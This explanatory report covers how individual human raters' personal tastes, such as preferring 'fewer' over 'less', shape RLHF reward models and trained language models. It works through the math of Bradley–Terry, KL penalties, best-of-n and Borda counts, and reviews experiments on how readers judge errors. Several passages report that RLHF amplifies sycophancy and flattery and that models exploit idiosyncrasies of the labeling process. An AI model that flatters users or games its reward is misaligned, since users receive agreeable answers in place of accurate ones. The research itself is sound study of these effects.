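# How individual raters' personal preferences shape reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

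## How a rater's choice becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. A rater, who may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices, fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict them, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The method is useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as clarity or tone. But each choice reflects everything that swayed the rater, including personal taste. Most published studies measure tendencies that many raters share, and far fewer examine the tastes of individual raters.

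Suppose a rater follows a style guide that uses "fewer" for things one can count and "less" for things one can't. The rater sees two answers from a language model to a question about cutting a household electricity bill. Both are sound and about equally long, but one recommends running "less loads of laundry" and the other "fewer loads of laundry". The rater dislikes the wording of the first and chooses the second. Colleagues who see the same answers don't care about the word and choose on other grounds. The task is to choose the more helpful answer, and the instructions don't cover "less" and "fewer".

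Each preference pair in the dataset contains the prompt, the two answers, and a label showing which one the rater chose, but usually not the reason for the choice. Some interfaces also let raters record how strong their preference is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce the response to a binary signal before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method. Mild irritation at the word "less" then counts as much as an objection to a dangerous mistake.

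### From a label to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI built theirs by removing the final layer of a language model, which produces words, and training the rest to output a score. Their 2022 paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and remains the standard description of the RLHF pipeline.

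Scores and choices are linked by the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for $y_1$ gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

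Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. It does so by minimising a loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, $r_\theta$ for the score it gives with those parameters, $D$ for the dataset of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum being averaged if the reward model is undecided, but only 0.11 if the model gives the rater's actual choice a 90% probability. Each training step raises the score of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the reward model had predicted the opposite choice.

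The loss does not identify which difference between the two answers caused the rater's choice, so one laundry pair is as consistent with a liking for any other difference as with a liking for "fewer". Over several hundred pairs from the same rater, however, "fewer" keeps appearing in the chosen answer, while the other differences appear sometimes in the chosen answer and sometimes in the rejected one. The reward model can then lower its loss by scoring answers that contain the word somewhat higher. In the usual set-up, the model has no information about who supplied which label. This pooled reward model is fitted to everyone's choices as if one person had made them, and the size of the increase depends partly on how many of the labels came from that rater.

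The number of pairs can also mislead, because pairs from the same ranking are not independent. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs that all reflect one person's taste. When the researchers shuffled such pairs into the dataset as though they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their loss, which also stops a long ranking from outweighing a short one. This fix addresses repetition within one prompt, but a rater who objects to "less" on every prompt still leaves a consistent pattern in the data.

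### From a score to the model's behaviour

The language model that learns from these scores is called the policy. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Reward models are reliable only on text resembling what the raters saw, so developers also discourage the policy from drifting too far. The usual objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, is:

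$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_p,\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

In this formula, $\phi$ is the set of policy parameters, $D_p$ is the collection of training prompts, $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The whole second term is the KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its strength. If the policy has become twice as likely as the starting model to write some answer, the penalty on that answer is 0.69 times $\beta$. If "fewer loads" earns slightly more reward than "less loads" and the answers are otherwise equal, training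 shifts probability towards "fewer" until the penalty for moving further outweighs the gain, so the shift can be large when $\beta$ is small.

Best-of-n sampling puts the same scores to use without changing the language model at all:

$$y^{*} = \underset{y_i \in \{y_1,\dots,y_n\}}{\arg\max}\; r_\theta(x,y_i), \qquad y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)$$

The model $\pi$ draws $n$ answers to prompt $x$, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer, $y^{*}$. When several answers are about equally good, a very small bonus for "fewer" is enough to determine which one the user receives.

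Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy without a separate reward model, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. It learns from the same labels, so the rater's taste can still influence the policy.

### Idiosyncratic preference, shared bias and label noise

The objection to "less" is an idiosyncratic preference: one rater or a few hold it, and most others are indifferent or opposed. A shared bias, such as a preference for lists, is a tendency that most raters have. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers have used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. Some of the answers with lists may have been better, so researchers also build counterfactual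 pairs, two answers that differ in only one feature, to test whether a judge responds to the feature itself.

Label noise is random error that favours no feature, such as a tired rater clicking on the wrong answer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows a case where noise is almost unavoidable, because ChatGPT offered two answers so close in content that choosing between them was hardly meaningful.

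Extra labels affect these cases differently. If ten people judge the same pair, stray clicks tend to cancel out, but a shared liking for lists remains, and more raters only make it look better established. The rater who dislikes "less" is outvoted nine to one when the other nine have reason to prefer the answer that uses it, but can still change the result when they are almost evenly split. With only one label per pair, this dislike is easily mistaken for noise because it appears as an occasional choice that the reward model failed to predict. It can be identified when the same person repeats it, which requires a dataset that records who labelled each pair.

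Raters can be unaware of their preferences, whether those preferences are rare or common. A low-salience feature of a text can sway a reader's choice without the reader noticing or mentioning it. A copy editor would readily notice "less loads" and could cite the rule, while another rater may only feel that the sentence is clumsy and call the other answer clearer. Biases that many raters share can be just as hard to notice. Lambert's textbook mentions prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer influences the choice too much. Developers often wouldn't think to cover such biases in the criteria they give raters.

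Researchers can also introduce a shared bias through the instructions they give raters. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions with clear answers. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, but they did not test that explanation.

In this literature, "idiosyncratic" can refer to something other than an individual rater's taste. Bharadwaj and colleagues use it for biases toward features peculiar to text from language models, namely length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. Reward models widely share these biases, and the study's human benchmark was a majority vote of three raters, which hides most individual taste. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues warned that models have an incentive to exploit idiosyncrasies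 "of the labeling process". Their warning concerns the process as a whole and also leaves open what any single rater contributes.

### Who the raters are

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI screened candidates partly on how well they recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. The reward model's dataset contained 33,000 prompts. If the contractors had shared the work evenly, each would have handled around 800 prompts, so one person's habits could have affected a fortieth of the data.

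Larger pools of crowdworkers do similar tasks through online platforms. Developers usually buy this labour from vendors. Lambert says a typical small contract costs about half a million dollars and runs for six weeks, with much of the early material thrown away while buyer and vendor refine the instructions. Users also supply choices. ChatGPT has shown people two answers side by side, many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and visitors to the public site Arena vote between the answers of competing models. Some companies train on these votes, and others use them only for evaluation. A user who votes once has far less influence than a contractor who ranks answers for months, but the user chooses by personal taste, without a screening test or written instructions.

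Many pairs of answers get only one label because a second label uses money that could have bought a judgement on a new prompt. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that "most comparisons are only labeled by 1 contractor for cost reasons". A single label can't show whether other raters would disagree, and their raters disagreed on roughly a quarter of comparisons when several people labeled the same ones.

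Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had learned the habits of particular people. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of choices by those left out, so most of what the models had learned was common across the groups. But this is weak evidence about a dislike of "less", because the word determines the choice in too few pairs to affect overall accuracy much. Using the same pool of raters for the final evaluation would not expose the problem either. Ziegler and colleagues called that practice perilous, since it shows only that the model has learned to satisfy those raters.

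### Human labels in 2025 and 2026

Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. AI judges, which are language models, now grade some answers against written criteria, and programs can often check results in mathematics or code. The large developers still use human preferences as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the materials for post-training, the stage that turns a general text predictor into an assistant, and Google (2026) lists them again in a later public summary of Gemini's training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes workers on data platforms who help improve the company's models through "preference selection".

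OpenAI is less specific, naming users, human trainers and researchers among those who provided or generated training data for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the company may train on ChatGPT interactions unless users opt out, and that vendors create some of the data, but it does not mention preference labels.

Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is not public. Outsiders also cannot easily learn about the raters. Google did not disclose who supplied its new human-generated data, what instructions they received or how much they earned, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of how much AI developers disclose.

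The reward model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) was trained only on human preference data, from raters at several vendors. It reads several answers together and learns to write out a score from 1 to 5 for each, rather than using the Bradley–Terry loss. The reward for an answer is the probability that it would get a 5. Microsoft combines this reward with AI judges and automatic checks, such as whether an answer stays under a word limit. It also uses both the reward model and AI judges to train towards its own style guide, which covers matters such as emojis, tables and tone. Microsoft AI writes in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) that human preference data are valuable because they show whether better benchmark results make for a better experience.

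The influence of raters' tastes also depends on how the reward model is combined with other rewards. Microsoft found that AI judges working from rubrics tend to make answers longer and more stylistically ornate, and it uses the human-trained reward model as one of the counterweights. Microsoft also gives some rewards priority over others. An unsafe answer gets the minimum reward whatever its other merits, evidently because the reward model had given a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke the safety policy in one audit. On prompts that test instruction following, the reward model's score counts only when all the sampled answers have followed the instructions equally well. Under such a rule, a learned preference for "fewer" could decide between answers that all did what the user asked, but it could not make up for ignoring the request.

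## What theory predicts when one reward model learns from many raters

One person's taste can still influence a reward model after labels from many people are pooled. If a few raters care about "fewer" and "less" and the majority is indifferent, the majority's choices on that point are random and don't cancel the small, consistent effect of the few who care. A majority with its own reasons for choosing differently does outvote them.

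### When 5% of raters care

Suppose that 5% of raters choose the answer with "fewer" 90% of the time, on pairs that differ only in that word, and that the other 95% choose at random. In a pool of 40 contractors, roughly the size of the InstructGPT pool, that is two people. The share of all choices that go to "fewer" is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.52$$

A reward model that fits these choices exactly predicts 52%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that prediction requires a score gap of

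$$\ln\frac{0.52}{0.48} \approx 0.08$$

More labels average out the label noise, but they do not remove the idiosyncratic preference or shrink this gap. With 2,500 independent labels on such pairs, the standard error of the choice rate is one percentage point, so 52% is barely distinguishable from an even split. With 250,000 labels, the standard error falls to a tenth of a point, and the gap is still 0.08.

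The next step is the policy. The KL-penalised objective has a known best solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels in comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, so training multiplies the odds of "fewer" against "less" by $\exp(0.08/\beta)$. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 2.2, so if the starting model used "fewer" half the time, the trained model uses it 69% of the time. At β = 0.02 the factor is about 55 and the share rises to 98%. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not forecast any particular training run.

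| Share of "fewer" before training | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 36% |
| 20% | 36% | 55% | 93% |
| 50% | 69% | 83% | 98% |

How much training changes an answer's features depends on the starting model as well as the penalty. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that for any feature an answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the starting model's rate of using it. If the model almost never writes "fewer loads", training will change that rate only slightly. They trace sycophancy to a shared bias, but the same algebra applies to a taste of any origin.

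Best-of-n sampling can amplify a bonus more. If "fewer" appears in 20% of samples and the answers are otherwise equal, any positive bonus for the word means the sampler will select an answer containing it whenever the batch has one. With 16 samples, the probability of that is $1 - 0.8^{16}$, or about 97%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to a different cause. They hypothesize that distressing work shifts what raters reward, which would give people who work under the same conditions a shared bias. If the shift affects a fifth of labels and adds 15 percentage points to the chance of choosing some style, the pooled rate moves from 50% to 53% and the score gap is about 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the effect in preference data. They also distinguish this shift from correlation between raters,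 which makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests but doesn't change the average shift. For example, 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 inside each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

In a small pool of raters, the influence of idiosyncratic preferences depends partly on chance. If 5% of potential raters care about "fewer", a random group of 40 has about a 13% chance of including none of them and about a 5% chance of including five or more. With five, the pooled rate is 55%, the reward gap is 0.20, and the policy's use of "fewer" at β = 0.1 rises from 50% to 88%. Two developers who follow identical procedures could train models with noticeably different habits because they happened to hire different raters.

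### What weakens the effect, and why near-ties matter

Opposite preferences offset each other. If another 5% of raters chose "less" 90% of the time, the pooled rate would return to exactly 50%. If only 2.5% did, the rate would be half as far from 50% as it would be with no opponents. This is a reason to expect disputed preferences about style to affect the reward model less than preferences that a few raters hold and nobody opposes.

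Large differences in quality can also weaken the effect of a rater's taste, depending on the method. In the best-of-16 case, if scores for the answers' other merits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the share of selected answers with "fewer" drops from 97% to just under half. With a standard deviation of one point, the share is about 22%, barely above the 20% in the unselected samples. The ideal KL-penalised policy still multiplies the odds of "fewer" by $\exp(0.08/\beta)$ however much quality varies, as long as the word is unrelated to the answers' other merits, because the policy can favour good answers and "fewer" at the same time.

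In practice, training rarely reaches that ideal. Developers stop before a weak incentive has had its full effect, and the reward model may be too coarse to represent the feature. Because the model uses one set of parameters for all answers, it cannot adjust the score of one word without affecting others. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which every rater prefers one answer but the fitted model ranks the other higher. These cases can arise when the score must be a weighted sum of fixed features. Since even a unanimous preference can be lost this way, a faint one can be too. The model may also make the opposite error and attach the bonus to something that merely accompanies "fewer", such as a formal tone.

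A bonus of 0.08 changes the order of two answers only when the answer without it leads by less than 0.08, which means that raters would otherwise have chosen the leading answer less than 52% of the time. Taste also affects the rater's own choices most when two answers are nearly tied. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the rater who picks "fewer" 90% of the time between equal answers, and a rival answer is so much better that ordinary raters choose it 99% of the time, this rater still chooses it about 92% of the time. Taste therefore shifts the rater's choices by 40 percentage points when the answers are equal and by about 7 when the rival is that much better.

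Near-ties should be common because both answers often come from the same model. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampled answers tend to be paraphrases of a few substantive replies, and that raters may have slight personal preferences among these near-duplicates. They expect these preferences to become a larger source of variation in reward as models write more fluent variants of the same answer.

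An even split can also hide a difference that matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the important difference is difficult to see. In Xing's model the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + a\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in quality that a careful reader would find, $a$ is the attention the rater gives to it, and $\eta$ is a default tendency such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose one answer is better by two points but the flaw in the other is subtle, so that $a$ is 0.02. Quality then contributes 0.04, and a bonus of 0.08 for wording outweighs it. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a consistent default of this kind exactly, as if it were part of the answer's quality, so a good fit to the data is no warning. Xing's model treats the raters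 as a single source of labels and so bears most directly on shared biases, but the pull that two people leave in a pool of 40 enters the same sum.

Majority voting is a common way to clean labels, but when most raters are indifferent, it exaggerates whatever small lead the minority has produced. If three randomly chosen raters judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority choice, the 52% in the example becomes 53%, and the score gap grows from 0.08 to 0.12. With 101 raters per pair, "fewer" would win the vote on about two-thirds of pairs.

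### Hidden context and the Borda count

The general result behind these cases comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example, and the instructions the rater followed are another. They proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French scholar. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to another answer in the set $\mathcal{A}$:

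$$B(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|-1}\sum_{y'\neq y} P(y \succ y')$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short version of the proof. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, changing any one score cannot reduce the loss, so each answer's average predicted win rate must equal its actual average win rate, which is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The argument assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer.

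The Borda count can differ from a majority vote. Suppose, for example, that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Comparison | Share choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 100% |

A beats both rivals, but its Borda count is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, because B wins 40% of the time against A and always against C. The pooled reward model therefore scores B highest. If C is removed, A comes first. The learned order of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer included, and near-duplicates of C would count as more wins for B.

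Siththaranjan and colleagues count an indifferent rater as half a vote for each side, so when all but a few raters are indifferent, the rest determine the order, however few they are. If one rater in a thousand always chose "fewer" and the others were indifferent, the pooled rate would be 50.05% and the score gap 0.002. The rank order would be the same as in the 5% example, but at β = 0.02 the gap would raise the rate of "fewer" from 50% to only about 52%. A real reward model would probably never learn so small a gap. If it did, best-of-n sampling among responses that were otherwise exactly tied would still pick "fewer" nearly every time.

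The Borda count also ignores much of the strength of a preference. In an example from the same paper, an assistant for college applicants learns from users who are mostly well off. Information about the Pell Grant, a form of US aid for low-income students, is a slight nuisance to most of them and very valuable to a few. Including it has the higher average benefit, but the pooled reward model gives higher scores to answers that leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data.

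The pooled order of answers generally matches their order by average benefit if the variation that hidden context causes is independent and follows the same distribution for every answer. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but a taste for a particular word does not, because it raises the value of only the answers that contain the word.

### Telling a mixed population from a uniform one

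*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a mixture of raters can produce choices that no single Bradley–Terry model reproduces, even if each rater follows such a model perfectly. In the case of A, B and C, a single set of scores would require the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B multiplied by the odds of B over C. The odds of A over B are 1.5, and B never loses to C, so the product would be infinite, but the actual odds of A over C are only 1.5.

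Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) showed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest to the pooled ones, as measured by KL divergence, with more weight on pairs that appear more often. How pairs are sampled therefore helps determine whose preferences the resulting model resembles.

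Such a misfit does not prove that raters have different tastes, because uneven attention alone can produce a similar reversal. In an example constructed by Xing, the best of three answers wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The second-best beats the worst 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see, and the fitted model ranks the second-best answer first. Xing also found inconsistencies of this circular kind in votes from Arena, and they exceeded sampling noise. One score per model therefore cannot fully describe the pooled votes, but this finding does not establish whether differences between voters are responsible.

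One label per rater makes the ambiguity worse. Halpern and colleagues compare a population in which everyone is indifferent with one that divides evenly between two strong and opposite preferences. Both produce a 50% choice rate. A second comparison from each rater can distinguish them, because people with strong preferences repeat their choice and indifferent people repeat it only half the time. The same applies to the 5% example, whose single labels are indistinguishable from those of a population in which everyone chooses "fewer" 52% of the time. Two choices by the same person on different pairs agree 50.1% of the time in the uniform population and 51.6% of the time in the mixed one. The difference is small, but it becomes easier to detect with more labels per person. After 100 such pairs, a rater who cares has chosen "fewer" about 90 times and an indifferent rater about 50 times.

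Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank language models by average benefit to users. Single comparisons measure a model's average probability of winning. Because the logistic curve compresses strong preferences, the model that wins more often can have the lower average benefit. Suppose that 70% of users benefit more from model A, by 0.2, and 30% benefit more from model B, by 1.0, on a scale where a difference of 0.2 makes a user choose the better model 73% of the time. A wins 51% of the comparisons, although B has the higher average benefit.

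The proposed remedy is to ask each user to repeat the comparison on the same task. The number of repetitions that guarantees a correct ranking grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average benefit between two models. Averaging the standard estimates for each user would require a number that grows with $1/\Delta^2$. The analysis assumes that repeated answers are independent, which is doubtful if people remember what they chose. Public data also fall far short of this design. An Arena dataset from January 2024 had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

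Another possible clue is the time a rater takes to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) combines choices and response times in one model, for cases where a developer never observes the same person twice.

Statisticians can model differences between raters in several ways, and the choice determines what counts as an error. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows the common Bradley–Terry scores with some probability and otherwise chooses at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes an earlier model in which a rater follows the common scores with some probability and the reversed scores the rest of the time. Both models allow for careless raters, and the second also allows for contrary ones, but neither can represent two equally careful raters who want different things. Applied only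 to pairs that differ in "fewer" and "less", such a model would treat the 5% who care about the distinction as reliable and the indifferent 95% as guessers.

A mixture model drops the assumption of a common scale. It supposes that there are $K$ groups of raters, each with its own scores $r_k$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big)$$

The weight $w_k(x)$ is the probability that a label on prompt $x$ came from group $k$. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, explain why the assumption matters. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) summarises their example, in which one rater who likes short and long texts but not medium ones leads to a very different model from two raters, one who likes short texts and one who likes long ones.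 Dumoulin and colleagues recovered the separate tastes in synthetic data by fitting one component per rater. They needed to know the number of raters, but not who had supplied which label. The tests of methods later in this report cover how well such estimators work on real labels.

### When the prompt gives the rater away

A pooled reward model's input includes the prompt but not the rater's identity. When raters write their own prompts, the prompts carry some information about them. The weights $w_k(x)$ in the mixture above represent this by varying with the prompt, and *MiCRo* (2025) uses prompt-dependent weights for this reason. An ordinary reward model has no explicit groups, but it can learn to reward a feature more on some kinds of prompt than on others.

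This could undo the dilution from pooling. Suppose the raters who care about "fewer" supply 5% of all labels but half of the labels on requests to edit a text, because they tend to make such requests. On those prompts the pooled choice rate is 70%, and the score gap is 0.85 instead of 0.08. At β = 0.1 the policy would write "fewer" more than 99% of the time when someone asks for an edit. Users who share the taste might be pleased, but others who ask for an edit would get "fewer" just as often, because the reward model would predict the rater's taste from the type of prompt.

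Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse this as confounding, where one unrecorded cause influences both the question and the answer. In their example, medical experts ask about specialised topics and also like detailed replies full of jargon. A reward model trained on these labels cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the experts' taste for jargon, so lay users who ask about the same topic may get replies they can't follow.

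They simulated the problem with HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, mostly on different kinds of prompt. They added synthetic labels to control how closely the rater's objective matched the type of prompt. When the match was perfect, all three reward models did well on combinations seen in training, but their accuracy fell to just below 55% when a prompt of one type was paired with the other objective. Accuracy improved as the match became looser. Because the models were given the rater's objective as an input, the experiment shows that they failed to separate objective from prompt, not that they can identify raters unaided. It also concerns two large groups with different aims. It remains a theoretical possibility that a reward model could learn a single rater's preferences in this way.

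Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture, which they did not test, about a shared bias. They expect labels from people who rate their own prompts to produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters, because people who write a prompt containing a misconception probably hold it and may therefore favour the answer that agrees with them. In both cases, assigning prompts to raters at random would remove the link between prompt and rater, so each personal taste would affect the labels only at its average rate across all raters.

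## Experiments on how readers judge grammar, spelling and style

The calculations so far assumed that a few raters dislike "less" and act on that dislike nearly every time. Experiments on readers give some idea of how strong such reactions are and how much they vary between people. Most report averages, which measure shared biases, but a few researchers also looked at which readers react more strongly.

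### Typos and grammar slips in emails

Boland and Queen (2016), in *If You're House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, asked 83 native English speakers on Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, to imagine they were students looking for a housemate. Each read 12 short emails from supposed candidates. Every email had three versions with the same content. One had no errors, one had two to four typos such as "abuot", and one had two to four grammar slips such as "your" for "you're". Each reader saw four emails of each type, and only one version of any email. After each email, the reader rated the writer from 1 to 7 on ten statements, for example that the writer seemed trustworthy or would be a good housemate. The ten ratings were so closely correlated that Boland and Queen averaged them into a single score.

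Each typo lowered the score by 0.16 points and each grammar slip by 0.07. A typical flawed email had three errors, which lowered its score by 0.47 points if they were typos and 0.22 if they were grammar slips. These averages describe a bias that readers shared regardless of age, education or time spent reading for pleasure. Typos may have lowered scores more because they are easier to see. In an earlier editing task by the same researchers, people noticed typos more often than grammar slips.

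Readers also filled in a standard Big Five personality questionnaire, which scores each trait from 1 to 5. Less agreeable readers were harsher on grammar slips. More conscientious readers were harsher on typos, as were readers lower in openness (curiosity and a liking for the unconventional). Introverts were harsher on both. In the table, a positive number means that readers with more of the trait penalised each error less.

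| Trait | Error | Change in score per error, for each extra point of the trait | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Grammar slip | +0.05 | −0.01 to 0.12 |
| Extraversion | Grammar slip | +0.03 | −0.03 to 0.08 |
| Extraversion | Typo | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | Typo | −0.08 | −0.16 to 0.00 |
| Openness | Typo | +0.04 | −0.04 to 0.12 |

Five of the ten combinations of trait and error type in the model passed the researchers' significance test, but only one of the five intervals excludes zero. The effects are also small on the seven-point scale. Three grammar errors would lower the rating by about 0.22 points for a reader of average agreeableness and 0.37 points for a reader one point less agreeable, though that difference is large relative to the penalty itself.

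More agreeable readers gave every email higher marks, by 0.30 points for each additional point of agreeableness. This was the largest personality effect, but it would not appear in preference data, because a rater who compares two answers is equally generous to both.

Boland and Queen's analysis accounted for some readers being more generous overall than others. It allowed readers to differ in their sensitivity to errors only as far as their traits and attitudes predicted the difference. The published figures therefore would not show whether any of the 83 readers had an unusually strong dislike of "your" for "you're". Finding such a reader requires a random-slopes model, a regression that estimates the average effect of a feature and how much that effect varies between raters.

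Readers' stated standards were a poor guide to their ratings. Before seeing the emails, they rated the importance of good grammar at 5.9 out of 7 on average. Those who rated it most important reacted less to typos than other readers and were no harsher on grammar errors. This pattern came from the extraverts, while introverts marked typos down regardless of how important they considered grammar. Boland and Queen suggest that people who value grammar may see a typo as a typing mistake rather than bad grammar, but they had predicted the opposite result and found this one difficult to interpret.

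The penalties for both kinds of error matched those in an earlier study of college students by the same two researchers. The personality results have less support. The closest later test is Hubert Lyall and Järvikivi (2021), *Listener’s personality traits predict changes in pupil size during auditory language comprehension*. They played sentences such as "He frequently have burgers for dinner" to 88 native speakers and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Less open listeners reacted more to these agreement errors, but agreeableness and conscientiousness made no difference. This only partly matches the email results, in which openness affected the response to typos but not to grammar errors. A wider pupil also doesn't show that the listener would choose against the speaker.

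### Noticing an error

Readers differ in which errors they notice, as well as in which ones bother them. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023) asked 211 Danish high-school students to read two texts for comprehension and underline every error they saw. On average, the students found 54 of the 100 errors in the texts, and individual totals ranged from 1 to 92.

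Ignorance of the rules explains few of the missed errors, because the students averaged 16.8 out of 17 on a grammar quiz afterwards. They found 71% of word-order errors but only 33% of misspellings. They missed half of the verb errors where the wrong form sounds the same as the right one, the nearest Danish equivalent of confusing "your" and "you're". Students who said language errors annoy them found slightly more, about two extra errors per point on the annoyance scale.

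These students were looking for errors. Raters who compare answers for helpfulness probably notice fewer errors, which limits how much their tastes can influence a reward model. If the rater who chooses "fewer" 90% of the time notices the word in only half of the pairs and chooses at random in the rest, the overall rate falls to 70%, and the effect on the pooled data is half as large. The effect would be larger if the word also disrupted reading for someone who didn't consciously notice it, and Boland and Queen suspect that errors annoy people partly because they interrupt fluent reading.

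### Spelling and trust

Spelling errors also make readers trust a text less. In *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties*, Witchel, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked 100 adults in the UK to rate nine paragraphs about multiple sclerosis, written like posts on a health forum. Each paragraph had zero, two or five misspellings. Readers moved an unnumbered slider between "completely untrustworthy" and "completely trustworthy", and the software recorded its position as a number from 0 to 100.

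Two misspellings lowered readers' trust by 5.9 points and five lowered it by 13.5, or just under three points per error in both cases. Each further error had about the same effect, at least up to five, so readers were not simply sorting the writers into careful and careless. Content alone produced a gap of about 29 points between the most and the least trusted paragraph, and five misspellings lowered trust by nearly half that much. Witchel and colleagues had picked a subject that most readers would not know, to bring out the effect of surface features. A rater who cannot check the facts in a model's answer is in much the same position as these readers.

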